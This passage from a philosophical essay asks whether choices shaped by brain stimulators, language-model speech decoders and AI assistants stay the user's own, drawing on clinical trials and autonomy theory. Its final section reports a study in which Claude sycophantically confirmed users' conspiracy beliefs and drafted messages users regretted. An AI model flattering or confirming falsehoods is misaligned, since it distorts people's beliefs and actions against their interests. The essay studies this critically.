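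Tremor rarely raises this difficulty, because hardly anyone has a reason to want one. Richter argues that people can delegate lower-level tasks to a device without giving up their moral autonomy, and steadying a hand seems a good example. Deciding how sad to be at a funeral is less clearly a lower-level task.

### Who has these devices now

Closed-loop stimulation is already an ordinary treatment for some kinds of epilepsy. *Open-Loop and Closed-Loop Neuromodulation Across Neurological Disorders Toward Personalized Brain Stimulation* cites a long-term study in which seizures fell by about 44% after one year and by a median of around 75% by the ninth. Adaptive stimulators for Parkinson's disease are also on the market, though the benefit varies a lot between patients.

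The main Parkinson's trial, ADAPT-PD, enrolled 68 people. According to *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease*, the investigators left about a third of them out of the analysis because they could not tolerate adaptive stimulation or their brain signals were too poor to guide it. Depending on the control method, adaptive stimulation did better than continuous stimulation in roughly 45% to 65% of patients. Forty-three of the 68 chose to stay on adaptive stimulation for the longer follow-up. The trial dropped those who went back to continuous stimulation, so its later results come from people who already liked adaptive stimulation.

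*Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson’s disease* describes a smaller study that followed eight patients at home for two weeks on each kind of stimulation. As a group, they reported better overall well-being with the adaptive kind, and six chose to keep it. But only three improved significantly when the researchers analyzed each patient separately, and all eight knew which kind they were getting. The device also made some wrong adjustments because of artifacts, which are electrical signals that do not come from the brain activity of interest. For people whose feet seem to stick to the floor as they walk, adaptive stimulation helped only about as much as continuous stimulation at the same frequency, according to *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank*.

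Ruth's device is much further from ordinary use. *Intracranial closed-loop neuromodulation as an intervention for neuropsychiatric disorders* began with 583 articles and found only five studies that had tried closed-loop stimulation inside the brain for a psychiatric illness. None had more than five patients, and only one concerned depression. *Closed-loop neuromodulation* describes the best-known case, in which fast activity in one patient's amygdala, a region involved in emotion, tracked the severity of the depression. Researchers implanted a device that stimulated a different region whenever this activity appeared, and the depression lifted quickly and did not return. Another patient might need a different signal, because the biomarkers of depression can vary greatly between people, according to *The Targets of Deep Brain Stimulation in the Treatment of Treatment‐Resistant Depression*.

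*Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues* describes an ongoing trial from which we should learn more. Researchers first place temporary electrodes in several brain regions and spend days looking for a signal that tracks the patient's depression and a place where stimulation relieves it. If they find a suitable place, the patient receives a permanent device. After a period of adjustment, each patient goes through several kinds of stimulation in random order without knowing which is which. In one, that signal triggers the current, and in another the current comes on at fixed intervals.

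This design is close to the test we need for the comparison with AI assistants, because the electrode stays in the same place while the rule for delivering current changes. If the researchers also asked patients whether their feelings and choices seemed to be their own, the answers would show whether self-adjustment matters apart from the current. The Parkinson's studies cannot show this because they mainly measured movement and well-being. It is encouraging when a patient wants to stay on adaptive stimulation, but the reason may just be that they walk better.

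### What the researchers worry about

Muñoz and colleagues interviewed 23 researchers, nearly all working on trials of adaptive DBS, about the ethical problems they saw. Thirteen (57%) raised concerns about patients' autonomy and control over the stimulation. More mentioned privacy (91%), safety (83%) and informed consent (74%), and fewer mentioned personality and identity (30%).

Some researchers thought that patients might feel less autonomous if they believed a computer was controlling their movements or mood. One expected this to trouble psychiatric patients more, because people tend to see a tremor as a malfunction and their mood as part of who they are. Another doubted that patients could fully consent at the start to a treatment that keeps changing, saying it was "almost as though the intervention is changing at each time point."

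Others were less worried. One, who had also raised the concern about feeling controlled by a computer, said that patients seem to know how the device is set and trust the researchers who control it. Another noted that patients in these trials have a controller and can switch to conventional stimulation at any time. Several did not want patients to have too much control, especially where the electrode stimulates the brain's reward system, because patients might overuse the stimulation. Many patients may agree, since Klein and colleagues had found that most of the people with open-loop devices they asked preferred to leave the settings mainly to clinicians.

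The 57% are researchers who brought up the subject, including some who were thinking of the dangers of giving patients too much control, so the figure doesn't measure how many patients have lost any autonomy. The researchers knew the devices well, but they were describing what might happen to other people. Their disagreement still shows that giving patients more control is not always safer, because a patient who can raise the current in the reward system may end up with less control over everything else.

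### How a speech decoder picks a sentence

When a paralyzed person tries to speak, the electrodes of a speech BCI record noisy signals that may fit several sentences. The decoder, the program that turns the signals into words, can use a language model to help choose between them. It gives every candidate sentence *w* a score and outputs the sentence with the highest one:

score(*w*) = log p(brain signals | *w*) + α log p(*w*)

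The first term measures how probable these signals would be if the person were trying to say *w*. The second measures how probable the sentence is according to the language model alone. The number α (alpha) sets how much weight the language model gets. The logarithm of a probability below 1 is negative, and the closer it is to zero, the higher the probability. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* describes a decoder for brain scans that also combines a language model with a model of how the brain responds to language.

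Suppose a man called Tomas tries to say something, and the decoder has narrowed it down to two sentences. Sentence A, "I want to go to Rome," scores −10 on the signals and −9 on the language model. Sentence B, "I want to go home," fits the signals less well, at −12, but scores −5 on the language model because people say it far more often. If the language model score is weighted by α, the totals are −10 − 9α for A and −12 − 5α for B, which are equal when α is 0.5.

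| α | A: "I want to go to Rome" | B: "I want to go home" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | −12 | A |
| 0.3 | −12.7 | −13.5 | A |
| 0.5 | −14.5 | −14.5 | Tie |
| 1 | −19 | −17 | B |

Tomas's brain activity is the same in every row. If these are natural logarithms, his signals favor "Rome" by a factor of about seven, and the language model favors "home" by a factor of about 55. Which word the implant selects depends on α, a number an engineer probably chose months earlier because it gave the fewest errors on test sentences.

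If Tomas meant Rome, a high α has replaced an unusual wish with a common one. The language model always pulls toward what people tend to say, so Tomas is most likely to lose his own words when he says something nobody would expect. Training the model on his old emails would help it match his style, but it would also pull his words toward what he used to say, and he may never have mentioned Rome.

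Tomas may be more fully the author when α is above zero. If he meant "home" but the signals were poor that morning, the language model corrected his sentence, and a decoder that relied on the signals alone would have written "Rome". People say likely things most of the time, so a decoder with a language model will usually come closer to what they meant.

When the signals carry little information, every candidate sentence fits them about equally well. The first term then barely separates the candidates, and the choice depends almost entirely on the language model. Shenderuk-Zhidkov and Hramov (2026), in *Large Language Models as a Semantic Interface and Ethical Mediator*, call this danger "agency erosion in translation." In their account, the BCI reduces a complicated state of mind to something as simple as agreement or refusal, and the language model then expands it into a polished statement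 that may have little to do with what the person meant. The paper is conceptual and reports no patients to whom this has happened. Paradromics, a company that makes BCIs, compares the problem to enhancing a blurry photograph with AI, which can only invent the missing details. The company has a commercial reason to stress the value of rich brain signals, but the formula supports its point.

### Checking the words before they go out

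Tomas can remain the author at any value of α if he sees the sentence before the device speaks it and can reject it. The brain signals were only evidence of what he wanted to say, but when he answers "Is this what you mean?" he is judging the finished sentence himself. If he reads "I want to go home," deletes the last word and tries again, the language model has slowed him down but has not made him say something he didn't mean.

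The time that correction takes matters, though. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Embracing Trustworthy Brain-Agent Collaboration as Paradigm Extension for Intelligent Assistive Technologies*, discuss the objection that language models turn BCI users into supervisors, who must watch every output for errors and correct them through a slow channel. A decoder that favors likely sentences will make plausible errors, which are especially hard to catch. Nobody in Tomas's family would find "I want to go home" odd enough to question. If correcting the sentence takes a minute, Tomas may let it stand and so confirm something he did not mean.

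Chen and colleagues think better design can reduce this burden. The system could show its confidence level, prompt the user when the signals are ambiguous, and learn from corrections. In Tomas's case, it could display both sentences whenever their scores are close. He would then have to check only those cases, though he would still miss any mistake made with high confidence.

Some systems already require a deliberate signal from the user. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* describes a Stanford study of inner speech, words people say silently to themselves, in which decoding began only when the participant thought the phrase "chitty chitty bang bang." This step protects private thoughts, but it does not check whether the decoded words are right. Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, showed trial participant Kenneth Shock telling his partner "I love you" through his implant. According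 to The News International's *Elon Musk's Neuralink patient uses brain implant to say 'I Love You'* (2026), he started the system, thought the phrase and confirmed the action. Confirming the action protects his authorship best if he can see the decoded words first.

"I love you" is also easy for any language model to predict, but that doesn't make it less his. A predictable sentence can still come from the person who says it, provided that the device would have produced a different sentence if he had meant something else.

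The best speech BCIs now pass this test most of the time. Casey Harrell, who has ALS, a disease that gradually paralyzes the muscles, used one from UC Davis in daily life for two years without researchers present. It was 99% accurate, Constantin (2026) reports in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*, and Harrell works full time. When the team first described the device, Harrell said of its effect on a relationship, "I can simply tell her how much I love her," as quoted in Scientific American's *Brain-to-Speech Tech Good Enough for Everyday Use Debuts*.

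### Replies written by a chatbot

Brad Smith, who also has ALS and cannot speak, was the third person to receive a Neuralink implant. His implant picks up signals from the part of the brain that controls movement, and a laptop turns them into cursor movements rather than sentences. Imagined hand movements worked poorly, so the team used signals related to Smith's tongue to move the cursor and to his jaw to click. "It just reads how I wanna move," he said, according to Fox News' *Brain implant enables ALS patient to communicate using AI*. He can type this way, but not fast enough to keep up with conversation.

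Smith and others therefore made a chat app that uses Grok, the chatbot from Musk's AI company. The app listens to the conversation and offers Smith several replies, and an AI copy of his old voice speaks the one he picks. When a friend wanted a gift idea for a girlfriend who loves horses, Grok suggested a bouquet of carrots.

The language model contributes much more here than it did to Tomas's sentence. Tomas's signals were evidence about the whole sentence, and the model only helped to interpret them. Grok writes its suggestions from what other people have said, before Smith has given any signal about what he wants to say. If the app offers four replies, his click only chooses one of them. He may not have wanted to say any of the four, and the list may not include the reply he would have thought of himself.

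Smith can still reject all four and type his own answer, so he decides what he says even when he has not written it. He chose to use the joke about carrots, for example, but Grok generated it, and a friend who didn't know about the app would have credited Smith with the wit. Smith has been open about how the app works, so he has not misled anyone about this.

His own view is favorable. "It is not perfect, but it keeps me in the conversation," he said, adding that it comes up with some great ideas. Before the implant, he used an eye-tracking device that worked best in dark rooms. He can now go outside and play Mario Kart with his children, and he said the implant gave him "freedom, hope and faster communication."

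These gains should affect how we judge the replies Smith borrows from Grok. A healthy person who lets a chatbot answer friends gives up a conversation they could easily have had in their own words. Without Grok, Smith would often have answered after the others had changed the subject. A reply he only selected may express less of him than one he wrote, but more than silence would. Still, most of the benefits he lists come from the cursor. He credits Grok mainly with helping him keep pace, and a faster speech decoder might let him do that in his own words.

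Neuralink has since connected Grok to an implant that decodes speech, as Гоменюк (2026) reported in *В нейроинтерфейс Neuralink встроили чат-бот Grok*. Shock, who has had ALS for seven years, silently says "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task, and a Grok agent carries it out on his computer. In the demonstration, it opened YouTube. Doing a task with a cursor can take dozens of small movements, and the user has to watch every one, as 凤凰网's *马斯克脑机接口最狠升级！Grok接入大脑，意念可操控AI了* (2026) points out. Shock now supplies one sentence, and the agent works out the steps.

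This saves him a lot of effort, but he also gives up the small decisions along the way. Giving them up hardly matters for opening a website, but it would matter more if he asked the agent to answer his mail, because he would then be in much the same position as someone with an always-on assistant. For now he has more initiative than a dots subscriber, because the agent starts only when he calls it.

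In the same demonstration, Shock phoned his wife for the first time in seven years. His side of the call came from the words he was trying to say, not from Grok. The implant turned those words into a synthetic voice and sent it straight to his iPhone.

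## What would make a choice shaped by a device still the user's own?

Philosophers worked on this question long before always-on assistants existed. They imagined people in whom a hypnotist, a drug or a neurosurgeon had planted a desire, and asked what would make the person's next choice their own. Their answers give four tests for a choice shaped by a device: whether the person endorses the motive, how the motive arose, whether good reasons would have changed the choice, and whether the person's relationships support their ability to choose.

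### Four tests

Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) starts from the fact that people have desires about their desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want to be rid of the craving. Frankfurt describes three addicts who cannot resist a drug. One hates the craving and always fights it in vain. Another never considers whether he wants to have it. The third is delighted with it and would try to bring it back if it faded. Frankfurt holds that this willing addict takes the drug of his own free will, because the desire that moves him is the one he wants to be moved by. Dworkin (1981), in *The Concept of Autonomy*, similarly argues that people are autonomous only when they identify with the influences that motivate them, but adds that they must come to do so in an acceptable way.

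That addition matters because someone could plant the endorsement along with the desire. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility* (2019) gives the example of Beth, whose manipulators make her want to study. She also wants to have this desire, so she passes Frankfurt's test. Yet many people would say she isn't responsible for what she does.

Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, looks instead at how a desire developed. He sets three conditions for the desire to be autonomous, which Mele (1993) quotes in *History and Personal Autonomy*. First, the person did not resist the desire's development when they paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if they had. Second, this lack of resistance is not due to anything that inhibits self-reflection. Third, the person's reflection is at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

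Alfred Mele proposes a condition that covers a narrower set of cases. In *Moral Responsibility*, Mele (2025) imagines a woman who worked hard to become exceptionally kind. Overnight, and without her consent, manipulators give her the values of a ruthless killer, and she acts on them the next morning. Mele argues that she does not act freely, because the sudden, radical change left her with none of her old values to support a different choice.

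John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue in *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a 1998 chapter, that a person controls an action when it comes from their own reasons-responsive "mechanism", such as ordinary deliberation. The mechanism must recognize reasons in a pattern that makes sense, and it must be able to produce a different action when there is good reason for one. For the mechanism to be their own, the person must also see themselves as the agent of what it produces.

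The fourth test comes from Goering, Klein and colleagues (2017), in *Staying in the Loop*. They worry that a closed-loop stimulator for a psychiatric illness may take the patient "out of the loop" in matters where people expect to be in conscious control. They extend to brain devices the idea that people develop and exercise their agency through relationships. For example, a friend who talks through a hard decision with you may leave you better able to make the next one, while a partner who always answers for you may leave you less able. On this account, we can ask whether a stimulator leaves its user more or less able to make decisions. *Deep Brain Stimulation and Relational Agency* discusses Brown's view that a stimulator is less than a fellow agent but more than a prop, since users must sometimes "negotiate and collaborate" with it.

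Frankfurt, Mele, and Fischer and Ravizza wrote mainly about moral responsibility, whereas Dworkin and Christman wrote about autonomy. Fischer (2010), in *A Companion to the Philosophy of Action*, argues that someone can be responsible for an action without being autonomous, because autonomy also requires that they be guided from within. Authorship seems closer to autonomy, so a choice that passes the reasons test may not be fully the person's own, even if we can fairly praise or blame them for it.

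### The Dutch patient

The Dutch patient chose the stimulation while it was off and his judgement was sound, but he was manic when he made his everyday choices with it on.

His choice of treatment does well on every test. Nothing in the case suggests that he disowned his wish to move and dress himself. His illness had left him with two bad options, but nobody had planted the wish. He also considered it during a long ethical evaluation. If the doctors had found a setting that let him move without mania, he would presumably have taken it. The doctors also restored his competence so that they could ask him, which is about as much as a relationship can do to support someone's agency.

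His choices while manic are harder to judge, because a manic man may fully endorse his own spending. In a later passage that Mele quotes, Frankfurt writes that when someone is wholeheartedly behind a desire, "it really does not matter how he got that way." But Frankfurt also requires the desire to fit reasonably well with the rest of the person's psychology, which may exclude a sudden spree. It is less clear that this would exclude spending during a mania that has lasted for months and affected everything else the man wants.

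Christman's conditions deal with mania more easily, because mania inhibits the reflection they require. But the man had agreed to the stimulation, and Christman accepts that someone could autonomously want a bizarre process to form their choices. I don't think this makes the manic choices his, or at least his consent doesn't show that they were. He accepted the mania so that he could move, not because he wanted it to make his decisions. His consent also means that Mele's condition doesn't apply to him, but that doesn't show he acted freely, because Mele describes only one way an action can fail to be free. The reasons test counts most clearly against the choices being his, since he kept running up debts when he had every reason to stop.

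According to Richter, Felicitas Kraemer thought the patient's decision mattered more as a question of authenticity than of autonomy, while Walter Glannon discussed it in terms of autonomy. If authenticity matters most, a man might reasonably give up some of his competence to live as the person he recognizes as himself. But if autonomy matters most, he used his judgement once to give up much of it afterwards, and we have to ask how far that decision can cover his later ones. Richter finds this kind of disagreement somewhat speculative and notes that Kraemer relied on the testimony of a single patient. A plainer explanation is that the patient preferred washing and dressing himself on a psychiatric ward to lying in bed in a nursing home. He could have preferred that without feeling more like himself when he was manic.

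### A declined invitation

Suppose Joel's assistant is allowed to answer "routine" messages for him. Over the past year he has turned down eleven of twelve dinner invitations. An old friend, Nadia, invites him to dinner on Saturday. While he is in a meeting, the assistant predicts that he will say no and sends her a warm refusal. Joel finds the message in the log that evening and is relieved.

His relief suggests that the assistant correctly predicted what he would have done. But suppose that Joel dislikes this habit and has wished for months that he saw more of his friends. He then resembles Frankfurt's unwilling addict, because the desire he usually acts on is not the one he wants to act on. An assistant that learns only from his behavior will learn which desire he usually acts on. Such an assistant would order the drug for the unwilling addict, because it would correctly predict that he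 would take it.

If Joel had typed the refusal himself out of laziness, it would have been his, however much he regretted it. People can freely do what they think they shouldn't, and Fischer argues that this weakness of will is a problem for theories that tie free action to a person's values. But the refusal would be Joel's in this way only if he had done something. When the assistant answers first, it acts on a forecast that he will give in to his laziness, and he hasn't given in that day.

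If Joel is content to stay at home, the endorsement test gives the opposite result, and his history matters more. He may have always liked quiet evenings. Or he may have cancelled a few dinners during a busy month, after which the assistant began placing a ready-to-send refusal beside every invitation, making it easier to say no than yes. On Christman's view, if Joel would have resisted this process had he noticed it, his refusal fails the history test even though he now endorses refusing.

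Suppose Nadia's last line mentions that she is moving to Chile. An assistant that only counts past refusals would decline anyway and fail the reasons test. A better one would notice the line and might even accept for him. Its process would respond to reasons very well, perhaps better than Joel does when he is tired, but it may not be *his* process. Ovenden's (2018) *Guidance control and the anti-akrasia chip* presents a counterexample to Fischer and Ravizza's account involving a chip against akrasia, or weakness of will. Joel's case raises a related difficulty, because a device can supply the responsiveness we were looking for in the person. Joel would have a better claim to the process if he had told the assistant which friends matter to him and when to ask, instead of only ticking a box marked "routine".

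The relationship test applies to Joel's relationship with Nadia as well as with the assistant. The refusal saved him a minute, but after enough warm refusals Nadia may stop inviting him, which would leave him with fewer choices. A friend who answered his mail would probably have pointed out that he kept turning her down and asked if something was wrong.

| Test | Dutch patient choosing treatment, stimulation off | His choices while manic | Joel's declined dinner |
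|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses the motive | Passes | May pass, if he is wholehearted | Fails if he wants to be more sociable; otherwise passes |
| Would not reject how it arose | Passes | Fails Christman's conditions; Mele's does not apply | Depends on how the habit grew |
| Good reasons would change the choice | Passes | Mostly fails | Fails if the assistant only counts past refusals |
| Relationships support his agency | Passes | Mixed: he can move and has care, but has lost his judgement | Mostly fails |

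The tests give the most different results for people who are happy with what a device has done to them. The endorsement test supports treating the contented Joel's choices as his own, and perhaps the manic patient's too, but the history and reasons tests can count against both.

### When the device has changed the judge

We usually ask people whether they endorse a change, but if a device has altered the values they judge by, their approval may just be another of its effects. Christman points out that manipulation can leave a person with coherent desires, and can even shape a whole coherent life.

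Gary Watson had already raised a related worry. If a desire becomes mine because a second desire approves of it, what makes the second one mine? Fischer compares this to the story that the earth rests on a giant tortoise, which leaves open what the tortoise rests on. Frankfurt answers that a decisive commitment ends the series. Someone who wholeheartedly wants to concentrate on their work has no further question to settle. But a device could produce the decisiveness as well as the desire, and manic people are often very decisive.

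In a footnote, Frankfurt supposes that another person deliberately made the willing addict an addict, and concludes that both may be fully responsible for his taking the drug. He compares them to two people who flick separate switches for the same light at the same moment. This position on responsibility is consistent, but it helps less with authorship, because we still don't know whether the addict's enthusiasm came from his own aims or from the person who made him an addict.

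We could ask the person before the device has affected them. The Dutch patient's doctors did something close to this. But a person's earlier judgment is not always better. Many of the Amsterdam patients had spent years controlled by their compulsions, and it would be odd to let their preferences from that time block their recovery.

People also cannot consent in advance to what nobody foresees. In *Closed-Loop Neurotechnologies, Agency and Mental Interference*, Tesink and colleagues (2026) imagine a woman who consents to a self-learning stimulator that is meant to work much like her antidepressants. After several months, it begins to stimulate her brain's reward circuitry instead, which prevents a depressive episode but makes her euphoric and impulsive. They argue that her consent probably did not cover this, just as agreeing to have a cyst removed does not cover whatever else the surgeon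 decides to do in the abdomen.

Christman's conditions do not fully avoid the problem either. To judge whether Ruth, the woman with the mood controller, would have resisted a change if she had noticed it, we have to decide whether we mean Ruth before or after the change. A device that impaired her ability to reflect would fail the conditions, but one that changed what she cared about without impairing that ability might pass. Dworkin, as quoted in Vice's *Personal Autonomy* (1999), excludes influences that make a person's identification with a motive "in some way alien to the individual", but we would need to know what belongs to the individual before we could say what is alien. Vice also argues that a person can satisfy both of Dworkin's conditions without being autonomous.

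Mele's approach has the advantage of not requiring us to ask the changed person. We compare the new values with the old ones and check whether the person consented. This works well for the kind woman who becomes a killer overnight, but poorly for an assistant that shifts its user's tastes a little each week, because Mele's condition requires a sudden and radical change. After three years, Joel might have changed as much as the woman did, though no single week would have looked like manipulation.

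Another option is to switch the device off and ask the user again, but without it the user may be depressed, in pain or full of compulsions, so neither state is neutral to judge from. Relatives are not neutral either. Pugh cites research in which people tended to see the "true self" as morally good, whoever was assessing it. A wife who says "this isn't really him" may partly mean that she doesn't like what he has become. Pugh warns that giving relatives too much authority could replace the patient's values with theirs.

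None of these methods is decisive, but the problem is less severe when a device has changed only part of a person. Most of the Amsterdam patients, for example, behaved differently but kept their values. A man who now accepts invitations on the spot can still ask whether this fits the friendships and convictions he has always had. If his outlook has changed as well, we can still check whether he can take an objection seriously, or give the change up if it starts to harm him. *Beyond History* argues that autonomy depends on how people keep their attitudes as well as how they acquire them, and that philosophers have neglected the former. How people keep their attitudes seems especially relevant when a device renews a motive every day. Checking for these abilities can't prove that the change came from him, but it does show whether he could still revise his new outlook.

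### Current and words

The strongest argument against comparing implants with assistants is still that people can dispute what an assistant tells them but can't reason with an electrical current. Tesink and colleagues report that writers on mental rights usually count significant changes made by directly altering the brain as interference with the mind, and quote a definition that depends on the use of "non-rational means".

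An influence bypasses someone's reason when it works without engaging their ability to assess it. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* describes the relevant capacities as those for critically assessing, endorsing and sustaining one's values. Words and images can bypass these capacities too. Fischer (1997) lists hypnosis and subliminal advertising alongside direct manipulation of the brain as influences that people tend to think rule out responsibility. So we need to examine how an assistant's message affects the user, and one way is to imagine replacing the reason it offers with a bad one. If Joel would have gone along just as readily, the reason had little to do with his decision.

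By this standard, an ordinary suggestion need not bypass the user's judgement. "Nadia is moving to Chile, so you may want to go" works only if Joel cares about seeing her. The same suggestion can bypass his judgement if it works because it arrives at midnight, or for the fifth time. Flattery often bypasses judgement too. If the assistant praises Joel for "protecting his energy" whenever he declines, the praise may feel good whether or not it is true. Sincere praise can be useful evidence that he is doing well, provided the assistant would also tell him when he isn't.

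A default contains no reason for choosing it. If the "decline" button is already highlighted, Joel may press it because that takes less effort. In this respect, the default works more like an implant's current than like an argument. But he can also choose a default on purpose, as Ana did with her standing rule about evenings.

Prediction is the most serious case, even though it may involve no persuasion. When the assistant declines for Joel, it acts before he has had a chance to think, without weakening his reasoning or appealing to his vanity. Better prediction would not fix this, because even if the assistant forecast his decision perfectly, he would not have made it himself. If he gets the message first and has an hour to object, he at least has a chance to think, though he may not use it.

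The contrast also fails in the other direction, since electrical stimulation can make people more responsive to reasons. If stimulation frees a woman with OCD to stop washing hands that she knows are clean, it briefly bypasses her reasoning but leaves her better able to act on it for the rest of the day. Pugh notes that psychiatric stimulation may be intended to have this effect. We therefore have to consider both how an influence works and the state in which it leaves the person.

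Designers could make more use of an assistant's ability to talk. *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025) describes two proposals for AI advisers on moral questions. One would work out what the user's stated values imply and recommend an action. The other would question the user, as Socrates did, so that they think more carefully themselves. Erler and Müller want advisers to justify every recommendation in detail. An adviser that only issued recommendations could follow Joel's values faithfully and still leave him with little to do. Questioning would keep him involved, but he would soon tire of it if it extended to everyday choices such as what to have for lunch.

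### Could the assistant be part of the user?

So far we have treated the person and the device as separate, an assumption Andy Clark and David Chalmers challenged in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people. Because he always carries it, can consult it easily and trusts what it contains, they count the address among his beliefs even before he looks it up. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark argues that it is human nature to build thinking systems that include outside resources, and that we should see our work with AI that way.

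Glannon makes a similar claim about implants in a passage that Tesink and colleagues quote, arguing that sharing control with a device is "not fundamentally different" from sharing it with the unconscious processes of a healthy brain. If that is right, the assistant's refusal might be no more foreign to Joel than a habit of his own.

Tesink and colleagues show that if the woman and her self-learning stimulator are one agent, as this view could imply, her unexpected euphoria no more violates her rights against interference than an unwanted memory would. Many people will see this as a reason to reject the view, at least for that device. Joel's assistant also differs from Otto's notebook, which contains only what Otto wrote and does not send letters, and a company can change how the assistant behaves overnight.

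Even if the assistant is part of Joel's mind, that would not make the refusal his in the sense that concerns us. People can disown what comes from inside them. The unwilling addict's craving is in his own brain, yet he rightly regards it as working against him, and a compulsion is also part of the mind of the person who has it. We would therefore still need the same four tests.

### Advisers, drugs and habits

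An obvious objection is that people's choices were shaped by other things long before these devices existed. People have always taken advice, drunk coffee and alcohol, and acted from habit. Christman says that no one is self-made, and *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* acknowledges that many everyday influences may bypass our control over our attitudes. If such influences were enough to stop a choice from being someone's own, hardly any choices would be.

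John Danaher used a version of this argument in 2018 to defend AI assistants. Much of what we do is already automatic, such as driving a familiar route. Danaher argued that if handing tasks to an assistant threatens our autonomy, then our own automatic processes should threaten it too. In 2020, Bauer and Dubljević replied that this comparison fails and that we can worry about assistants without having to worry about our own automatic processes.

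There are good grounds for resisting it. A company with commercial interests makes Joel's assistant, while his habit of staying in wasn't designed by anyone. Erler and Müller cite Bauer and Dubljević on the danger that a company could build an adviser to nudge users toward choices that benefit the company or its partners. Habits can also work against us, and advertisers exploit them, but a company can't program a habit directly as it can an assistant.

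Timing is another difference. *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin* describes two imaginary cases that Fischer contrasts. In one, somebody designs a person's life at its beginning and then leaves them alone. In the other, somebody manipulates the person directly as they act. Fischer thinks the person can be responsible in the first case but not in the second. Most of what parents and teachers do to us is closer to the first case, because we have years to question it. An always-on assistant can influence every message and adapt when we push back.

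The objection is right that influence alone does not make a choice someone else's, and that people can be worse than machines. A domineering husband who answers all his wife's invitations would fail most of the four tests more badly than Joel's assistant does. A good secretary might pass them all. Secretaries have long declined dinners for busy employers, and nobody thinks those employers have lost control of their lives. But the secretary knows which friends matter because the employer has said so, and would have asked the employer about Nadia.

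## Do AI assistants change what people believe and decide?

Joel is invented, but many real people ask an AI system to write their messages or tell them what to do. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analyzed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude during one week of December 2025. They wanted to know how often a conversation might leave someone situationally disempowered, meaning that the person holds inaccurate beliefs about reality, makes value judgements that are not authentically their own, or acts in ways that don't fit their values.

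Their example is a person deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might distort this person's beliefs by convincing them that the forest is only degraded scrubland. It might lead them, without their noticing, to rank economic growth above nature when they care more about the forest. Or the person might know the facts and want to save the forest, but be short of time and ask the assistant to write their public comment. If they submit a comment that misstates their position, their action conflicts with their values.

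This definition covers more than authorship. Someone who supports the project because they saw an inaccurate map has a false belief, but the choice may still come from their own aims and judgement. Sharma and colleagues include false beliefs because these can also lead people to do things they later regret. The case of the forest lover who submits a comment they don't agree with is closer to that of Ana, the teacher who sent a refusal after reading one line of it.

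### Potential and actual disempowerment

A transcript seldom shows what a person values or what they did after closing the chat, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compare it to a doctor's power over a patient. The potential is always there because the doctor controls the prescriptions and much of what the patient understands about the illness. It becomes actual disempowerment only if the doctor acts against what the patient considers their own interest.

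No researcher read the conversations without permission. One Claude model first filtered out those with little relevance, such as purely technical requests. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe, separately for beliefs, value judgements and actions. For beliefs, failing to correct a user's wrong statistic was mild and confirming a delusion about a government plot was severe. For actions, asking "should I send this now?" was mild, regularly handing over significant decisions was moderate, and handing over many decisions in several areas of life was severe.

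Sharma and colleagues compared the ratings with human ones, and more than 95% were within one level. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a "moderate" rating meets it even when a human chose "severe". They also warn against treating the rates as precise.

Anthropic gives the rates in its own account of the study. The table's last column applies them to a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, a number Sharma and colleagues assume for illustration.

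| What the conversation might distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Severe cases a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | about 76,000 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | about 48,000 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | about 17,000 |

Severe potential for any one kind of distortion thus appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. For beliefs the rate was 0.076%, which would be 76,000 conversations a day out of 100 million. One heavy user could account for several of these conversations, so 76,000 is not a count of people. Other chatbots may have quite different rates.

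The overall rates are low partly because so many people use Claude for work that involves few personal values. Software development made up about 40% of the conversations, and fewer than 1% of those had moderate or severe potential for any kind of distortion. The rate was about 8% for relationships and lifestyle, and about 5% each for health and for society and culture. (All three rates are slightly higher in a chart in Anthropic's account.) An assistant that reads someone's personal mail and answers their invitations would presumably deal with subjects like these more often.

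The potential for distortion generally rose with users' vulnerability, emotional attachment to Claude, dependence on it, and tendency to treat it as an authority. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis.

### "It wasn't me"

To find actual disempowerment, the raters looked for people who said they regretted what they had done or who had acted on a false belief. They found distorted actions in 0.018% of the conversations and distorted beliefs in 0.048%, but no distorted value judgements in the December sample. The true rates are probably higher, since someone who regrets a message has little reason to tell the chatbot.

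One summary describes about 50 of the regretful users, who had sent romantic interests, relatives and former partners messages that Claude drafted or coached them to write. Many regretted it immediately. They used phrases like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition", and some were then blocked or rejected. A language model wrote the summary to protect privacy, so the quotes may not be the users' exact words.

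Another summary describes people who asked Claude for romantic messages, sometimes over more than a hundred exchanges. Claude told them what to write, which emojis to use and how many hours to wait before replying. They sent the texts with few or no changes and came straight back for the next one.

They had pressed "send", so in one sense it plainly was them. They seem to have meant that the words, and perhaps the decision, did not come from them, which is a complaint about authorship. But people also say "it wasn't me" about angry messages they typed without any help, and blaming Claude may be easier than admitting a misjudgement. The method also mostly finds messages that turned out badly, because someone whose AI-written love letter worked had no reason to complain, even though they may have been no more its author.

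People with distorted beliefs rarely complained. Some had come to think that family members or intelligence agencies were conspiring against them, and Claude had told them their suspicions were "CONFIRMED". They canceled subscriptions, ended relationships or sent confrontational messages, and most kept their beliefs. They resemble the patients with hypomania who had no complaints while their families saw the damage. Claude more often confirmed false claims out of sycophancy, telling users what they wanted to hear, and seldom invented the claims itself. Users built on each confirmation and returned for another.

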